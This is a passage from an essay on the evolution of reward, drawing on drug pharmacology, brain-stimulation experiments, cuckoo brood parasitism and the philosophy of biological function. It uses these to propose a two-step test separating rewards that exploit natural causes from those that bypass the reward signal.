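Their argument from dosing is that smokers adjust how they smoke to keep the nicotine in their blood fairly constant, and that adults rarely die of an overdose even though the lethal dose is only 30 to 60 mg. In 2014, however, the pharmacologist Bernd Mayer traced this figure to doubtful nineteenth-century self-experiments and estimated that a fatal dose is at least 500 mg. A smoker absorbs 0.5 to 2 mg per cigarette, a margin of safety wide enough that avoiding a fatal dose doesn't require a precise regulator.

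Steady nicotine intake is weak evidence for a specialised mechanism to regulate it. The rats in Stein and Ray's experiment kept the current to their own brains within fairly narrow limits, though their ancestors could not have evolved a mechanism for regulating electric current. Intake of both current and nicotine could stay steady because low doses are rewarding and higher doses are unpleasant. For regular smokers, withdrawal also makes too little nicotine unpleasant.

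The hypothesis does better at explaining why children avoid drugs. In a sample of 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, 1,111 lived with a smoker, yet only 33 had more than 10 nanograms of cotinine per millilitre of blood, and even those levels could have come from other people's smoke. Coffee drinking follows a similar age pattern, although children face far fewer restrictions on it. Hagen and colleagues argue that if drugs simply hijacked the system that responds to sugar, children should like them as much as adults do. They think children avoid drugs because toxins are especially dangerous to a developing brain.

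But a child who spits out coffee never takes in enough caffeine to find it rewarding. A strong dislike of bitter things is enough to explain the pattern, even if drugs can readily activate the child's reward circuit. Hagen and colleagues are convincing on the history, since plant toxins are not new, but they have not yet shown that the brain evolved to seek out controlled amounts of these toxins.

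### Alcohol and the genes that make it unpleasant

Alcohol provides some of the best evidence that human populations can evolve in response to a drug. The body breaks alcohol down in two main steps. One enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, a toxic compound that causes flushing, nausea and a racing heart. A second enzyme then removes the acetaldehyde.

The gene variant ADH1B\*2 speeds up the first step, and ALDH2\*2 slows the second. Both are common in East Asia, and both make people less likely to become dependent on alcohol, ALDH2\*2 especially. In 1982, Susumu Harada and colleagues reported that about 40% of healthy Japanese people lacked the working form of the second enzyme, compared with about 2% of patients treated for alcoholism.

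The DNA around ADH1B\*2 suggests that selection made the variant common. Yi Peng and colleagues (2010) dated its spread in East Asia to between about 10,000 and 7,000 years ago, around the time people there began to grow rice, which they could ferment into alcohol. Kevin Galinsky and colleagues (2016) found signs of selection on the same variant in Europeans.

It is less certain that drinking was the cause. Other changes in diet or disease could also explain a match in timing with rice farming. Human ancestors also encountered alcohol long before farming. Matthew Carrigan and colleagues (2015) reconstructed ancient versions of another alcohol-processing enzyme and found that a single mutation about 10 million years ago made it roughly 40 times better at breaking down alcohol. The mutation arose in a common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas that may have eaten fermenting fruit from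 the forest floor.

If selection did favour these variants because of drinking, it made alcohol less pleasant without changing the reward circuit. That protection has limits. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues (1994) found that the share of Japanese alcoholics who carried one copy of ALDH2\*2 rose from 2.5% in 1979 to 13% in 1992. The gene can hardly have changed in 13 years, so social changes must have led more carriers to drink despite it.

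### Defences inside the brain

Defences in the mouth and liver can't stop something that is already in the brain. In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) asks how brains might have evolved to resist parasites that manipulate behaviour. He concentrates on interference with the brain and hormones and excludes cuckoos, which manipulate their hosts through the senses. The countermeasures he describes are therefore defences against bypassing, and he divides them into four kinds.

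| Kind of defence | Example | How drugs get past it | How electrodes get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the brain | The barrier between blood and brain keeps out dopamine from the blood | Nicotine, heroin and cocaine cross the barrier easily | A surgeon puts the wire through it |
| Make manipulation more costly | Cells respond only to large amounts of a messenger | The user takes a bigger dose | The user turns up the current |
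| Make signals more complex | Cells release messengers in pulses or in combination | Nicotine makes the cells produce their own signals | Current does the same |
| Make the system more robust | Feedback counteracts an unusual rise | The user takes more, or takes it more often | Stronger or more frequent current can offset some of the feedback |

Making manipulation take more energy works mainly because parasites are small. A worm has little energy for making brain chemicals, while its host can easily make more. People who grow, refine or buy drugs don't have this limit.

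Complex signals protect against intruders that have to imitate them. Injecting serotonin into small crustaceans called gammarids reproduces all the behaviours that parasitic worms cause in them, while raising dopamine in rodents doesn't reproduce the attraction to cats that the parasite *Toxoplasma* can cause. But a drug or current that excites dopamine cells doesn't need to imitate anything, because the cells release their usual messengers themselves.

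Feedback has more effect. Dopamine cells partly offset cocaine by firing less, and repeated use of many drugs leads to tolerance. Del Giudice suggests that some tolerance to psychiatric drugs may come from mechanisms that evolved against parasites. This is speculative, as he says, because feedback helps keep any system stable. Pulses also have other advantages, such as carrying more information.

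Del Giudice also describes three limits on such defences, including energy and computing capacity. A brain that requires more of a messenger for each signal must use energy to make more of it. Complicated defences also need spare nerve cells and reliable signals, which small brains lack. A jewel wasp, for example, injects venom containing dopamine or something like it directly into a cockroach's brain, then leads the cockroach to its nest as food for its larvae. This is probably the nearest thing in nature to an injected drug, although its purpose is to control the cockroach and not to reward it.

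Selection will not favour a defence against manipulation of reward circuits if attacks are rare, do little harm or come after the animal has reproduced. A defence can also interfere with the brain's normal work. For example, strong feedback would make a reward circuit harder to manipulate, but it could also stop the circuit from responding quickly when something good happens.

### Satiety and the gut's check on sweetness

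The body has better defences against misleading food. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. At first the mice drank about equally from both, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. The preference came from sugar detectors in the gut, which the sweetener does not activate.

Fullness makes food less rewarding, partly through hormones. Fat cells release leptin, and Jonathan Hommel and colleagues found in 2006 that it makes dopamine cells fire less in rodents. An empty stomach releases ghrelin, and Alfonso Abizaid and colleagues reported the same year that it makes these cells fire more.

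Heroin and electrodes don't trigger these checks, but the circuit can still respond to satiety hormones from other sources. Hunger makes rats value electrical stimulation more at some electrode sites. In 2000, Stephanie Fulton, Barbara Woodside and Peter Shizgal found that leptin reduced this effect.

A gut hormone may even reduce the reward from a drug. Semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after meals. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less in a laboratory session. The trial was small and does not show exactly where in the brain semaglutide acted, but it suggests that signals of fullness could restrain the response to alcohol if drinking produced enough of them.

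### Good at eggs, bad at chicks

The checks on food evolved because animals often encountered foods that differed in value. Such checks are less likely to evolve against exploiters that are rarer or harder to tell from the real thing. One such exploiter, the common cuckoo, lays its eggs in the nests of smaller species. According to *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls*, the cuckoo chick removes the host's eggs or chicks from the nest, and at a week old it can beg as loudly as a whole brood.

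Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, puzzled over why hosts are so good at detecting cuckoo eggs and so bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. Some hosts distinguish finely between eggs. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, put foreign eggs in the nests of grey bushchats in China, the birds rejected 93.3% of the white eggs of another species but only 5.56% of blue model eggs. Yet host parents will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than themselves.

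Wadhawan (2013) recounts that Dawkins and Krebs compared such a parent to a heroin addict, who knows the drug is harmful but can't stop because the drug manipulates the nervous system. The comparison blurs the distinction between exploiting a reward's causes and bypassing its signal, since the chick stimulates the parent's eyes and ears, while heroin acts inside the brain.

The cuckoo chick may not be as irresistible as the comparison implies, either. In the late 1990s, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble studied reed warblers, which feed a cuckoo chick about as much as a normal brood. They concluded that the cuckoo's rapid calls make up for its showing only one open mouth instead of several. Noble and colleagues also found that the cuckoo's red mouth was not a supernormal stimulus for three common hosts. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the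 Parental Care* reports that barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, fed their chicks less often when Tian, Han and colleagues played them recordings of the calls.

### Rare enemies and unequal stakes

Even so, many hosts do raise cuckoos. Dawkins and Krebs explain this partly by what they called the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that fails to escape a fox dies, while a fox that fails to catch a rabbit only misses a meal, so selection should be stronger on the rabbit, all else being equal. Cuckoo hosts are in the fox's position, because parents that are fooled may breed successfully another year, while a cuckoo chick that fails to fool them dies. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, applies the principle to parasites in general, since a host usually loses only part of its fitness to them.

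Rarity matters too. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, but many hosts never encounter a cuckoo. Dawkins called the general idea the rare-enemy principle. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, built it into a mathematical model of predators and prey:

selection on prey = aP / (mN + asP)

P is the number of predators, N the number of prey, a the number of attacks each predator makes in a given time, s the share of attacks that succeed, and m the prey's death rate from other causes. Suppose a and m are both 1 and s is 0.5. With equal numbers of predators and prey, the strength of selection on the prey is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. With 100 prey for each predator, it is 1 / 100.5, or about 0.01. Each successful attack is still fatal, but selection for escaping is about one sixty-seventh as strong as when the numbers are equal.

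McLean and colleagues conclude that rarity can easily outweigh the life–dinner principle. For a host that rarely meets cuckoos, rarity and the life–dinner principle both imply weak selection for resistance. A drug that our ancestors rarely encountered would likewise have had little effect on their evolution, even if it was deadly.

### When rejecting a fake costs more than accepting it

A defence can do harm by rejecting the real thing. Suppose that a share q of nests contain a cuckoo, and that a new habit of rejecting suspicious eggs or chicks catches a share d of the cuckoos, each time saving the parents C young. It also makes a mistake in a share f of the other nests, costing them B young. The habit pays only if:

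q × d × C > (1 − q) × f × B

A realistic value of q is 0.87%, the share of yellow-throated bunting nests that common cuckoos parasitised over five breeding seasons in China (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*). The other numbers here are invented. We assume the habit catches 90% of cuckoos and makes mistakes in 1% of normal nests.

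Parents that throw out a cuckoo egg in time save a whole brood of four, and if they throw out one of their own by mistake, they lose one egg. Once the cuckoo has hatched and removed the other eggs, that brood is lost. Rejecting the chick then only gives the parents time to try again, which might add one young on average. The parents would have to abandon the nest to reject a chick, so doing this by mistake would lose them all four of their own young.

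| For every 1,000 nests | Young saved | Young lost by mistake | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject eggs, 0.87% of nests parasitised | 31 | 10 | +21 |
| Reject chicks, 0.87% parasitised | 8 | 40 | −32 |
| Reject chicks, 20% parasitised | 180 | 32 | +148 |

With these numbers, parents do better by checking their eggs and accepting every chick, as many real hosts do. Rejecting chicks becomes worthwhile only when cuckoos parasitise more than about 4% of nests.

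Learning can make mistakes even more harmful. In 1993, Arnon Lotem pointed out that if a bird learned to recognise its chicks from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. Learning to recognise eggs is less risky, because the bird's own eggs are usually still in the nest beside the cuckoo's. Some birds do reject cuckoo chicks, however. In 2003, Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the chicks of one kind of cuckoo.

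*Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (Holen et al., 2001) models how far a parasite can exaggerate a signal before hosts do better by rejecting it. In the model, an unusually strong signal is more likely to come from a parasite, so a host does best to accept only signals below a certain threshold. This threshold falls as parasites become more common. If cuckoos are rare, their chicks can beg more intensely than any normal chick and still be accepted. As cuckoos become more common, hosts that reject the most intensely begging chicks leave more offspring, and exaggerated begging no longer benefits the cuckoos.

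The lack of a defence can therefore be stable rather than a sign that evolution is lagging behind. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race* describes Oliver Krüger's work on the Cape bulbul in South Africa, which accepts the Jacobin cuckoo's eggs although they look nothing like its own. The eggs are too large and thick-shelled for the bulbul to remove easily. The bulbul could abandon the nest instead, but later nests face more predators and more cuckoos. Many cuckoo eggs also fail to hatch in time to do much harm. Krüger calculated that accepting the egg was the bulbul's best option.

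Selection also can't prepare an animal for signals that no one has sent yet. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, simulated this with "actors", which could vary in appearance, and "reactors", which chose how much effort to give them. An effort of 0.5 was best for the reactors, but the actors always gained from more. Effort stayed at 0.5 when only one appearance was possible, but usually rose higher when there were several, because random mutations changed the reactors' responses to appearances that no actor was using. Like the open-ended preferences described earlier, these changes did no harm until an actor happened on an appearance that drew too much effort. That appearance then spread before the reactors could evolve resistance.

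Suppose a mutation made the dopamine cells in reward circuits ignore unusually strong input. It would protect an animal from some drugs but also make it slower to learn where it had found a nest full of honey. If honey was common and drugs were rare, the mutation would do more harm than good. A bitter taste receptor has less of a drawback because it responds to the toxin itself, so the animal can avoid the poison and still learn from large rewards.

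### Why rich food and electrodes differ from poisons

Plant toxins were common enough that selection produced strong but incomplete defences against them. Sugar and fat, by contrast, were usually good for the animals that ate them. Satiety limits how much people eat, but evolutionary biologists disagree about why the limit isn't stricter.

In 1962, the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured "thrifty" genes, which help the body to store fat when food is plentiful. John Speakman objected in 2008 that if famine had strongly selected for such genes, almost everyone would have them by now, yet many people in rich countries stay lean. He also pointed out that famines mostly kill small children and the elderly, whose fat stores make little difference to how many children they have. He suggested instead that predators once kept our ancestors from getting too fat to escape. In his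 account, when fire, weapons and group living reduced this danger, mutations that let people become fatter no longer did much harm and could spread by chance.

Neel's theory implies that selection sometimes favoured overeating, and Speakman's implies that selection stopped preventing it. On either view, selection against getting fat was weak. It may still be fairly weak, because diabetes and heart disease usually develop after people have had most of their children. For most people, sweet and fatty food has also been plentiful for only a few generations.

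Sullivan and colleagues note that the electrode current in Olds and Milner's experiment has no natural parallel in the rat's evolutionary history. In the formula above, q is therefore zero, so even the best defence against electrodes would bring no benefit, and any mistakes it made or resources it used would reduce fitness.

Such a defence would also be hard to build. Nerve cells fire when the voltage across their membranes changes, and an electrode changes that voltage from outside. A cell that ignored such changes couldn't respond to its neighbours either. The brain could perhaps ignore any burst of dopamine that didn't follow a taste or another familiar signal. But animals also need to learn from new rewards, and a rule strict enough to stop the electrode might prevent that.

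## How can selected effects separate exploiting a reward's causes from bypassing its signal?

Novelty alone can't separate exploiting a reward's causes from bypassing its signal, because boiled sweets and electrodes are both new in evolutionary terms. An explainer from Stanford Medicine (2025) lists sugary food, nicotine, alcohol, drugs, slot machines and digital media together as products engineered to raise dopamine faster and further than natural rewards do. Valerie Darcey's milkshake study gives some reason to doubt this for food. Even if it were true, the list would omit how each product raises dopamine.

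Evolutionary history is more useful for determining what the reward circuit evolved to respond to. That requires what philosophers of biology call a theory of function, an account of what it means for a part of the body to be for something.

### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but only the pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a reason in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets it out, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump.

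Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. In a 1976 reply, Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so by Wright's formula the leak has the function of releasing gas, which few people would accept.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of selection. Neander's 1991 paper *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the view that a trait's function is its selected effect, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why hearts that pump are common today. The leak has no such history, because it doesn't descend from earlier leaks that spread by releasing gas.

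This theory also explains how a part can fail. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, uses this point against theories that define function only by what a thing does now. In Robert Cummins's theory, for example, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. Millikan objects that clouds would then arguably have the function of making rain, although they have no purpose. Cummins's approach is good for tracing how a mechanism works, but it applies equally to a reward circuit on cocaine and one responding to fruit, and gives no reason to treat either as the standard.

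If function depends on history, then an exact double of a living person, formed by chance from molecules, would have a heart that pumps but has no function. Millikan accepts this odd consequence. More practically, what is common today doesn't determine what a part of the body is for. Even if every rat in a laboratory had an electrode in its brain, the rats' reward circuits wouldn't be for responding to electric current.

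Critics point out that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, long before the theory of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is not analysing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Her definition is like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and people could recognise water before they knew any chemistry.

Joshua Christie and colleagues raised a harder objection in 2022, arguing that selection is often too complicated for a single effect to explain a trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trait may help its owner when it is rare but harm its owner when it is common. This seems less of a problem for the ability to taste sugar, which helps an animal feed no matter how many others have it.

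### Selection within a lifetime

Several philosophers apply the same idea to learning, much as Skinner treated reinforcement and natural selection as forms of one process. Millikan (2021), in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, imagines training a person to blink by smiling after each blink. The blinking then has a new purpose, to produce smiles, because the person's learning system has done what it evolved to do.

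Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, describes an animal that can run, jump or pull a lever. Pulling the lever brings a food pellet, so the animal does it more often. A correct explanation of why the animal pulls the lever is that doing so brings the reward. This explanation has the same form as the one about hearts, so Garson concludes that trial-and-error learning creates functions too.

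Earlier theorists generally held that only things that reproduce or are copied can acquire functions through selection. Behaviours are hard to fit into this view, since an animal may keep one habit and lose another without copying either. Garson argues that lasting longer than the alternatives is enough, and his main example is the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that if they covered one eye of a newborn kitten, most cells in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. If both eyes are covered, however, the cells go on responding to both, so lack of use can't explain the first result. The connections from the open eye must have displaced those from the covered eye, and on Garson's view they now have the function of carrying visual information.

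One objection is that this gives functions to almost anything that lasts. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting waves. Garson replies that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting, and one rock's survival usually makes no difference to another's. Rocks that grind against each other are a more difficult case, and Garson has since conceded that his earlier wording created new problems. Learned behaviours meet the requirement fairly easily. A rat can't groom or explore while pressing a lever, so a habit that takes up more of its time leaves less for others.

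### Four kinds of mismatch

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, uses selected effects to define mismatch. The definition includes changes that make a trait worse at producing its selected effect, even if they do no harm. For example, mice that live where there are no cats can't use any mechanisms they have for escaping from cats. This counts as a mismatch, although the mice are better off.

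Cofnas distinguishes four types:

| Type of mismatch | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underdevelopment | The trait doesn't develop properly | Thalidomide in the womb stunts a baby's arms |
| Ineffectiveness | The trait develops but can't produce its effect | Pale moths stand out on trees that pollution has darkened |
| Misrepresentation | The animal mistakes one thing for another, or fails to detect it | Jackdaws that people have raised try to court people |
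| Misresponse | The animal's responses no longer fit together or achieve their purpose | A cat in a flat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish |

Supernormal stimuli belong under misrepresentation. Cofnas gives the example of food sweetened with refined sugar, which presents a familiar cue, sweetness, at an unfamiliar strength. He also counts sugar-free sweetened food as misrepresentation because it attaches sweetness to the wrong kind of thing.

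His clearest illustration is a marine bacterium that does badly in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere is also downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface. If someone moved the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would lead it up to the surface. They would still be working properly, but their pull would no longer lead to low oxygen, much as size and speckles no longer accompany a live chick when a gull sits on a dummy egg.

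Cocaine and electrodes don't appear in Cofnas's table, and it isn't obvious where they would go. Cocaine stops the dopamine transporter from producing its selected effect, which looks like ineffectiveness. An electrode's current activates nerve fibres that normally respond to food, among other things, and the brain then reacts as if something good had arrived. That looks more like misrepresentation, the same type as refined sugar. The four types explain well why old traits go wrong in new surroundings, but they don't sort rewards by where each one acts in the chain.

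### Why pressing and foraging both have a function

Learned behaviour makes the problem harder. Cofnas takes from Millikan's earlier work the principle that if an animal repeats a behaviour because it brought a reward, the function of that behaviour is to obtain the reward. A monkey that climbs a fig tree and a rat that presses a lever for current are both repeating what raised their reward signal before. On this principle, the rat's pressing has a function and performs it, just as the monkey's climbing does.

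"Reward" here could mean either what the animal gets or the internal signal. If it means what the animal gets, the function of the monkey's climbing is to get figs, the function of the rat's pressing is to get current, and both functions are equally genuine. If it means the internal signal, climbing and pressing have the same function. Either way, the function of the behaviour doesn't show what is unusual about the rat.

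Garson mentions in passing that neuroscientists would not generally call self-stimulation in rats a function of the dopamine cells, but would regard it as a by-product or accident. The rats' habit of pressing the lever could still have a function of its own, because the habit was shaped by the electrical current, whereas the cells were shaped by evolution. The habit can therefore perform its function by making the cells do something that is not part of theirs.

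Perhaps one should look past a behaviour's immediate function to the purpose behind it. Cofnas explains this with another of Millikan's examples, the honeybee's dance. One dance may have the function of sending other bees 100 metres north, but the purpose behind all such dances is to lead bees to nectar. Similarly, the immediate function of pressing the lever is to get current, but the learning mechanism behind the pressing evolved because it tended to produce behaviour that brought things such as food, water and mates, and current is none of these.

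But this standard draws the line in the wrong place. Sweets fail it when someone eats them after a large dinner and pass when a starving person eats them, though the sugar acts on the same receptors in both cases. An electrode could also pass. If stimulation made a depressed patient well enough to eat, work and raise children, the current might increase the patient's fitness, but it would still reach the circuit without going through any detector.

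Cofnas gives the example of a pet cat that learns to shake its owner's hand for a treat. He argues that the cat's learning mechanism has not performed its function, which is to connect hunting with eating. One could reasonably describe that function more broadly, as learning whatever brings food, in which case the mechanism has performed it. On either description, the treat affects the cat's brain through its nose, tongue and gut, just as a mouse would.

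The simplest comparison is between two rats pressing identical levers in identical boxes. One gets food pellets and the other gets current through an electrode. Both make the same movements, and both formed the habit because pressing raised the reward signal, but it did so by a different route in each rat.

### Two steps

This suggests a test with two steps:

1. Find out what the reward circuit evolved to respond to.
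2. Ask whether the reward strengthened the behaviour through that response or around it.

The first step is to establish the history of the species, and comparing species is a good way to do that. Cats eat little except meat, and Xia Li and colleagues reported in 2005 that one of the two genes for the sweet receptor no longer works in cats. Birds in general lack that gene. Hummingbirds, however, live largely on nectar, and Maude Baldwin and colleagues found in 2014 that their receptor for savoury tastes has changed so that it detects sugar. The ability to detect sugar has therefore decayed in animals that had little use for it and evolved again in animals that needed it. This is strong evidence that in animals that eat fruit or nectar, selection maintained a response to sweetness because of the food that came with it.

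The first step is to identify what the whole circuit responds to, which must be something in the outside world, such as sugar, or a condition of the body, such as the arrival of sugar in the gut. Dopamine doesn't qualify, even though cells in the striatum evolved to respond to it, because it carries the circuit's response from one cell to another. If it did qualify, cocaine would pass the test by giving those cells more dopamine. So would anything else that raised dopamine, and we could never use the test to identify a bypass.

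The second step is about causes within one animal's life, and experimenters can often check it by disabling the detectors. When researchers silenced the route from gut to brain, mice no longer learned to prefer sugar, so that kind of learning must go through the gut's detectors. Silencing the same detectors should make little difference to a rat that presses a lever for current, because the electrode excites fibres further along.

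Millikan's definition of function gives some support to asking how a mechanism achieves its effect, since this is already part of the theory. When one device produces another item, such as a learned habit, the item can inherit a function only if the device normally does its job by producing items like it. A learning system normally gets an animal fed by strengthening whatever led its detectors to respond to food.

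### Honey, sweets, cocaine and current

Numbers make the test easier to follow. Suppose that a hungry rat can eat honey, eat boiled sweets, take cocaine through a catheter or press a lever for current. To keep things simple, suppose also that its reward circuit evolved to respond only to sweetness on the tongue and sugar in the gut, and that it adds the two together:

intact reward = tongue reading + gut reading

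Each reward gets two scores. The first is the signal it actually produces. The second is the signal it would produce in the same state of the world, with the same food in the rat's mouth, the same drug in its blood and the same lever under its paw, if everything downstream of the detectors worked as it evolved to work. The transporter would then take dopamine back at its usual rate, and nerve fibres would fire only when detectors or other cells made them fire. All the numbers are invented.

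| Reward | Tongue reading | Gut reading | Signal produced | Signal from the intact mechanism | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Sweets | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Cocaine | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Current | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The sweets keep their whole reward, even though it is larger than the honey's or the cocaine's, while cocaine and current lose all of theirs. The size of the signal doesn't affect the result. Sweets would still exploit the causes of reward, and cocaine would still bypass them, if their scores were 50 and 1 respectively. This matters because dopamine measurements don't reliably rank food and drugs.

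The second step asks about learning, so the scores should go into the learning rule. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a prediction that starts at zero, five rewards bring the prediction to about 97% of the signal:

| Behaviour | Prediction after five rewards | Prediction if the mechanism had been intact |
|---|---|---|
| Eating honey | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Eating sweets | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Taking cocaine | 13.6 | 0 |
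| Pressing for current | 17.4 | 0 |

With an intact mechanism, the rat would have learned to eat sweets just as quickly, but it would never have formed a habit of taking cocaine or pressing a pedal for current. In Olds's experiments, the rats whose pedal did nothing behaved much like this imaginary rat and soon almost stopped pressing.

This test leaves the stimulus in place and restores the mechanism. A test that removed the stimulus would fail every reward, including natural ones, since honey would lose its reward without sugar, just as sweets would.

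The same arithmetic works for mixtures. Suppose the rat drinks sugar water containing cocaine, and the sugar contributes 15 units and the drug adds 14, for a total of 29. The intact mechanism would give 15, so 14 of the 29 units, or about 48%, come from bypassing, and the rest come from exploiting. The effects of real drugs usually won't just add to those of food. Cocaine also amplifies the natural signal from food, so the drug's share may depend on what the animal is eating.

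Researchers also can't measure the second score directly in an animal on cocaine, so they have to infer it from what the detectors respond to and how the circuit behaves without the drug. A rough inference is enough for pure cases like these four. The inference is harder when a reward affects some detectors but not others, as sweeteners do.

### What is established and what is inferred

The selected-effect theory, the functions of learned behaviour and the four types of mismatch all come from published philosophy. The two-step test and the scoring method are inferences from that work that Millikan, Garson and Cofnas don't make themselves. The riskiest part is inferring what a circuit would have done from what it is for. Evolutionary history can support the claim that a circuit evolved to respond to sugar, but only physiology can show how large a signal the intact circuit would produce.

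The first step also depends on getting the evolutionary history right. If Hagen and colleagues were correct that brains evolved to seek controlled doses of plant toxins, then the circuit would have evolved to respond to some toxins as well as to sugar, and tobacco might be classified differently.

The same theory of function is central to the debate over whether addiction is a disorder, but the test doesn't settle that debate. The neuroscientist Marc Lewis regards addiction as a result of the brain's normal capacity to form habits. Wakefield (2017), in *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?*, replies that it is a medical disorder, because addicted people become sensitised to things outside the brain's biological design. According to Discover's *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain*, Wakefield thinks the brain can be healthy while a person's mechanisms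 for making choices go wrong.

Kern (2025), in *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis*, doubts that selected effects can always decide such cases. If a drug takes over the mechanisms for pleasure and desire, those mechanisms must still be working in some sense, or there would be nothing useful to take over. Whether anything has malfunctioned is then unclear, and Kern argues that people end up settling the question by appeal to their values.

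Kern may well be right about disorder, but bypassing doesn't require anything to be broken. In the scoring above, "intact" means only that the signal depends on the detectors in the way it evolved to. In a self-stimulating rat, the current goes around the detectors even if every cell is healthy and fires as it should when excited. Bypassing and disorder can also occur separately in people. A patient given a single dose of morphine after surgery has bypassed the causes of reward without having a disorder. Someone who can't stop eating biscuits may have a disorder, even though the biscuits still act through the detectors.

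### A learner that knows nothing about reward

The first step of the test is to identify what caused the circuit to be the way it is, and the second is to identify what caused the signal to rise. Neither step depends on what the learner believes or wants, so the test doesn't require the learner to have any model of reward.

This fits Millikan's account of learned behaviour. Millikan observes that an eye blinks to keep out sand, but neither the eye nor the animal has to represent that purpose. Likewise, the person who learned to blink for smiles need not have thought about smiles, consciously or unconsciously, because reinforcement gave the blinking its purpose.

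Representation may still be involved at a lower level. Cofnas argues that any animal that adjusts to its surroundings needs inner states that represent them. A chameleon, for instance, can turn brown on a brown branch only if something inside it varies with the branch's colour. By the same reasoning, activity in a monkey's taste nerves could represent sugar. But a state that represents sugar is far less than a model of the dopamine system and how to influence it.

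The test therefore works on very simple learners. In the fruit flies described earlier, sugar reinforced the approach to an odour through the taste cells, while light on the dopamine cells bypassed them. We can say this confidently without knowing whether a fly has any concept of reward. The same is true of a program whose only memory is a table of moves and expected rewards.

An agent's understanding and intentions don't determine whether it is exploiting the causes of reward or bypassing them. A neuroscientist who eats chocolate solely to raise her dopamine may understand her reward circuit very well, but she is still exploiting the causes of reward, because the sugar and fat have to act on her tongue and gut. A rat that presses a lever for current is bypassing those causes, though it has presumably never had a thought about dopamine. A test based on intentions would therefore misclassify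 both the neuroscientist and the rat.

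## Which cases does the selected-effect test leave unclear, and do rival tests do better?

The first step of the two-step test is to identify what a reward circuit evolved to respond to, and there can be several correct answers. Philosophers have debated the example of the frog for decades. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Near a pond these are often flies, which are food, but a frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. The detector that triggers the snap could be for finding small, dark, moving things, flies, or food.

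### What is a frog's detector for?

In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that natural selection can't determine whether the function of its snapping is to catch flies or to catch small, dark, moving things. If every small, dark, moving thing near the pond is a fly, snapping at such things helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at flies, so either description fits the frog's history.

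The problem remains even if some of the moving things are specks of dirt, because a useful trait usually helps its owner through a series of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, find better grazing and leave more young. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, calls such a series a "concertina" of functions.

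Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, takes an example from Papineau in which a person wants to eat something sweet. The desire's functions are to get the person to eat something sweet, get sugar into the body, raise metabolic activity and eventually pass on genes. A diet drink fulfils the first function but not the second.

Neander and Millikan disagree about what the frog's prey signal stands for. Neander argues that selection can't have favoured a sensitivity the frog's visual system never had. Nothing in that system responds to how nutritious an object is, so she concludes that the detector is for small, dark, moving things. Millikan starts from the part of the frog that uses the signal. The tongue feeds the frog only when there is food in front of it, so she takes the signal to stand for food. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has therefore made a mistake on Millikan's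 view but not on Neander's.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes a trade-off that Manolo Martínez had pointed out earlier. The frog's signal will be correct more often if it stands for small, dark, moving things, but a correct signal is worth more to the frog if it stands for food.

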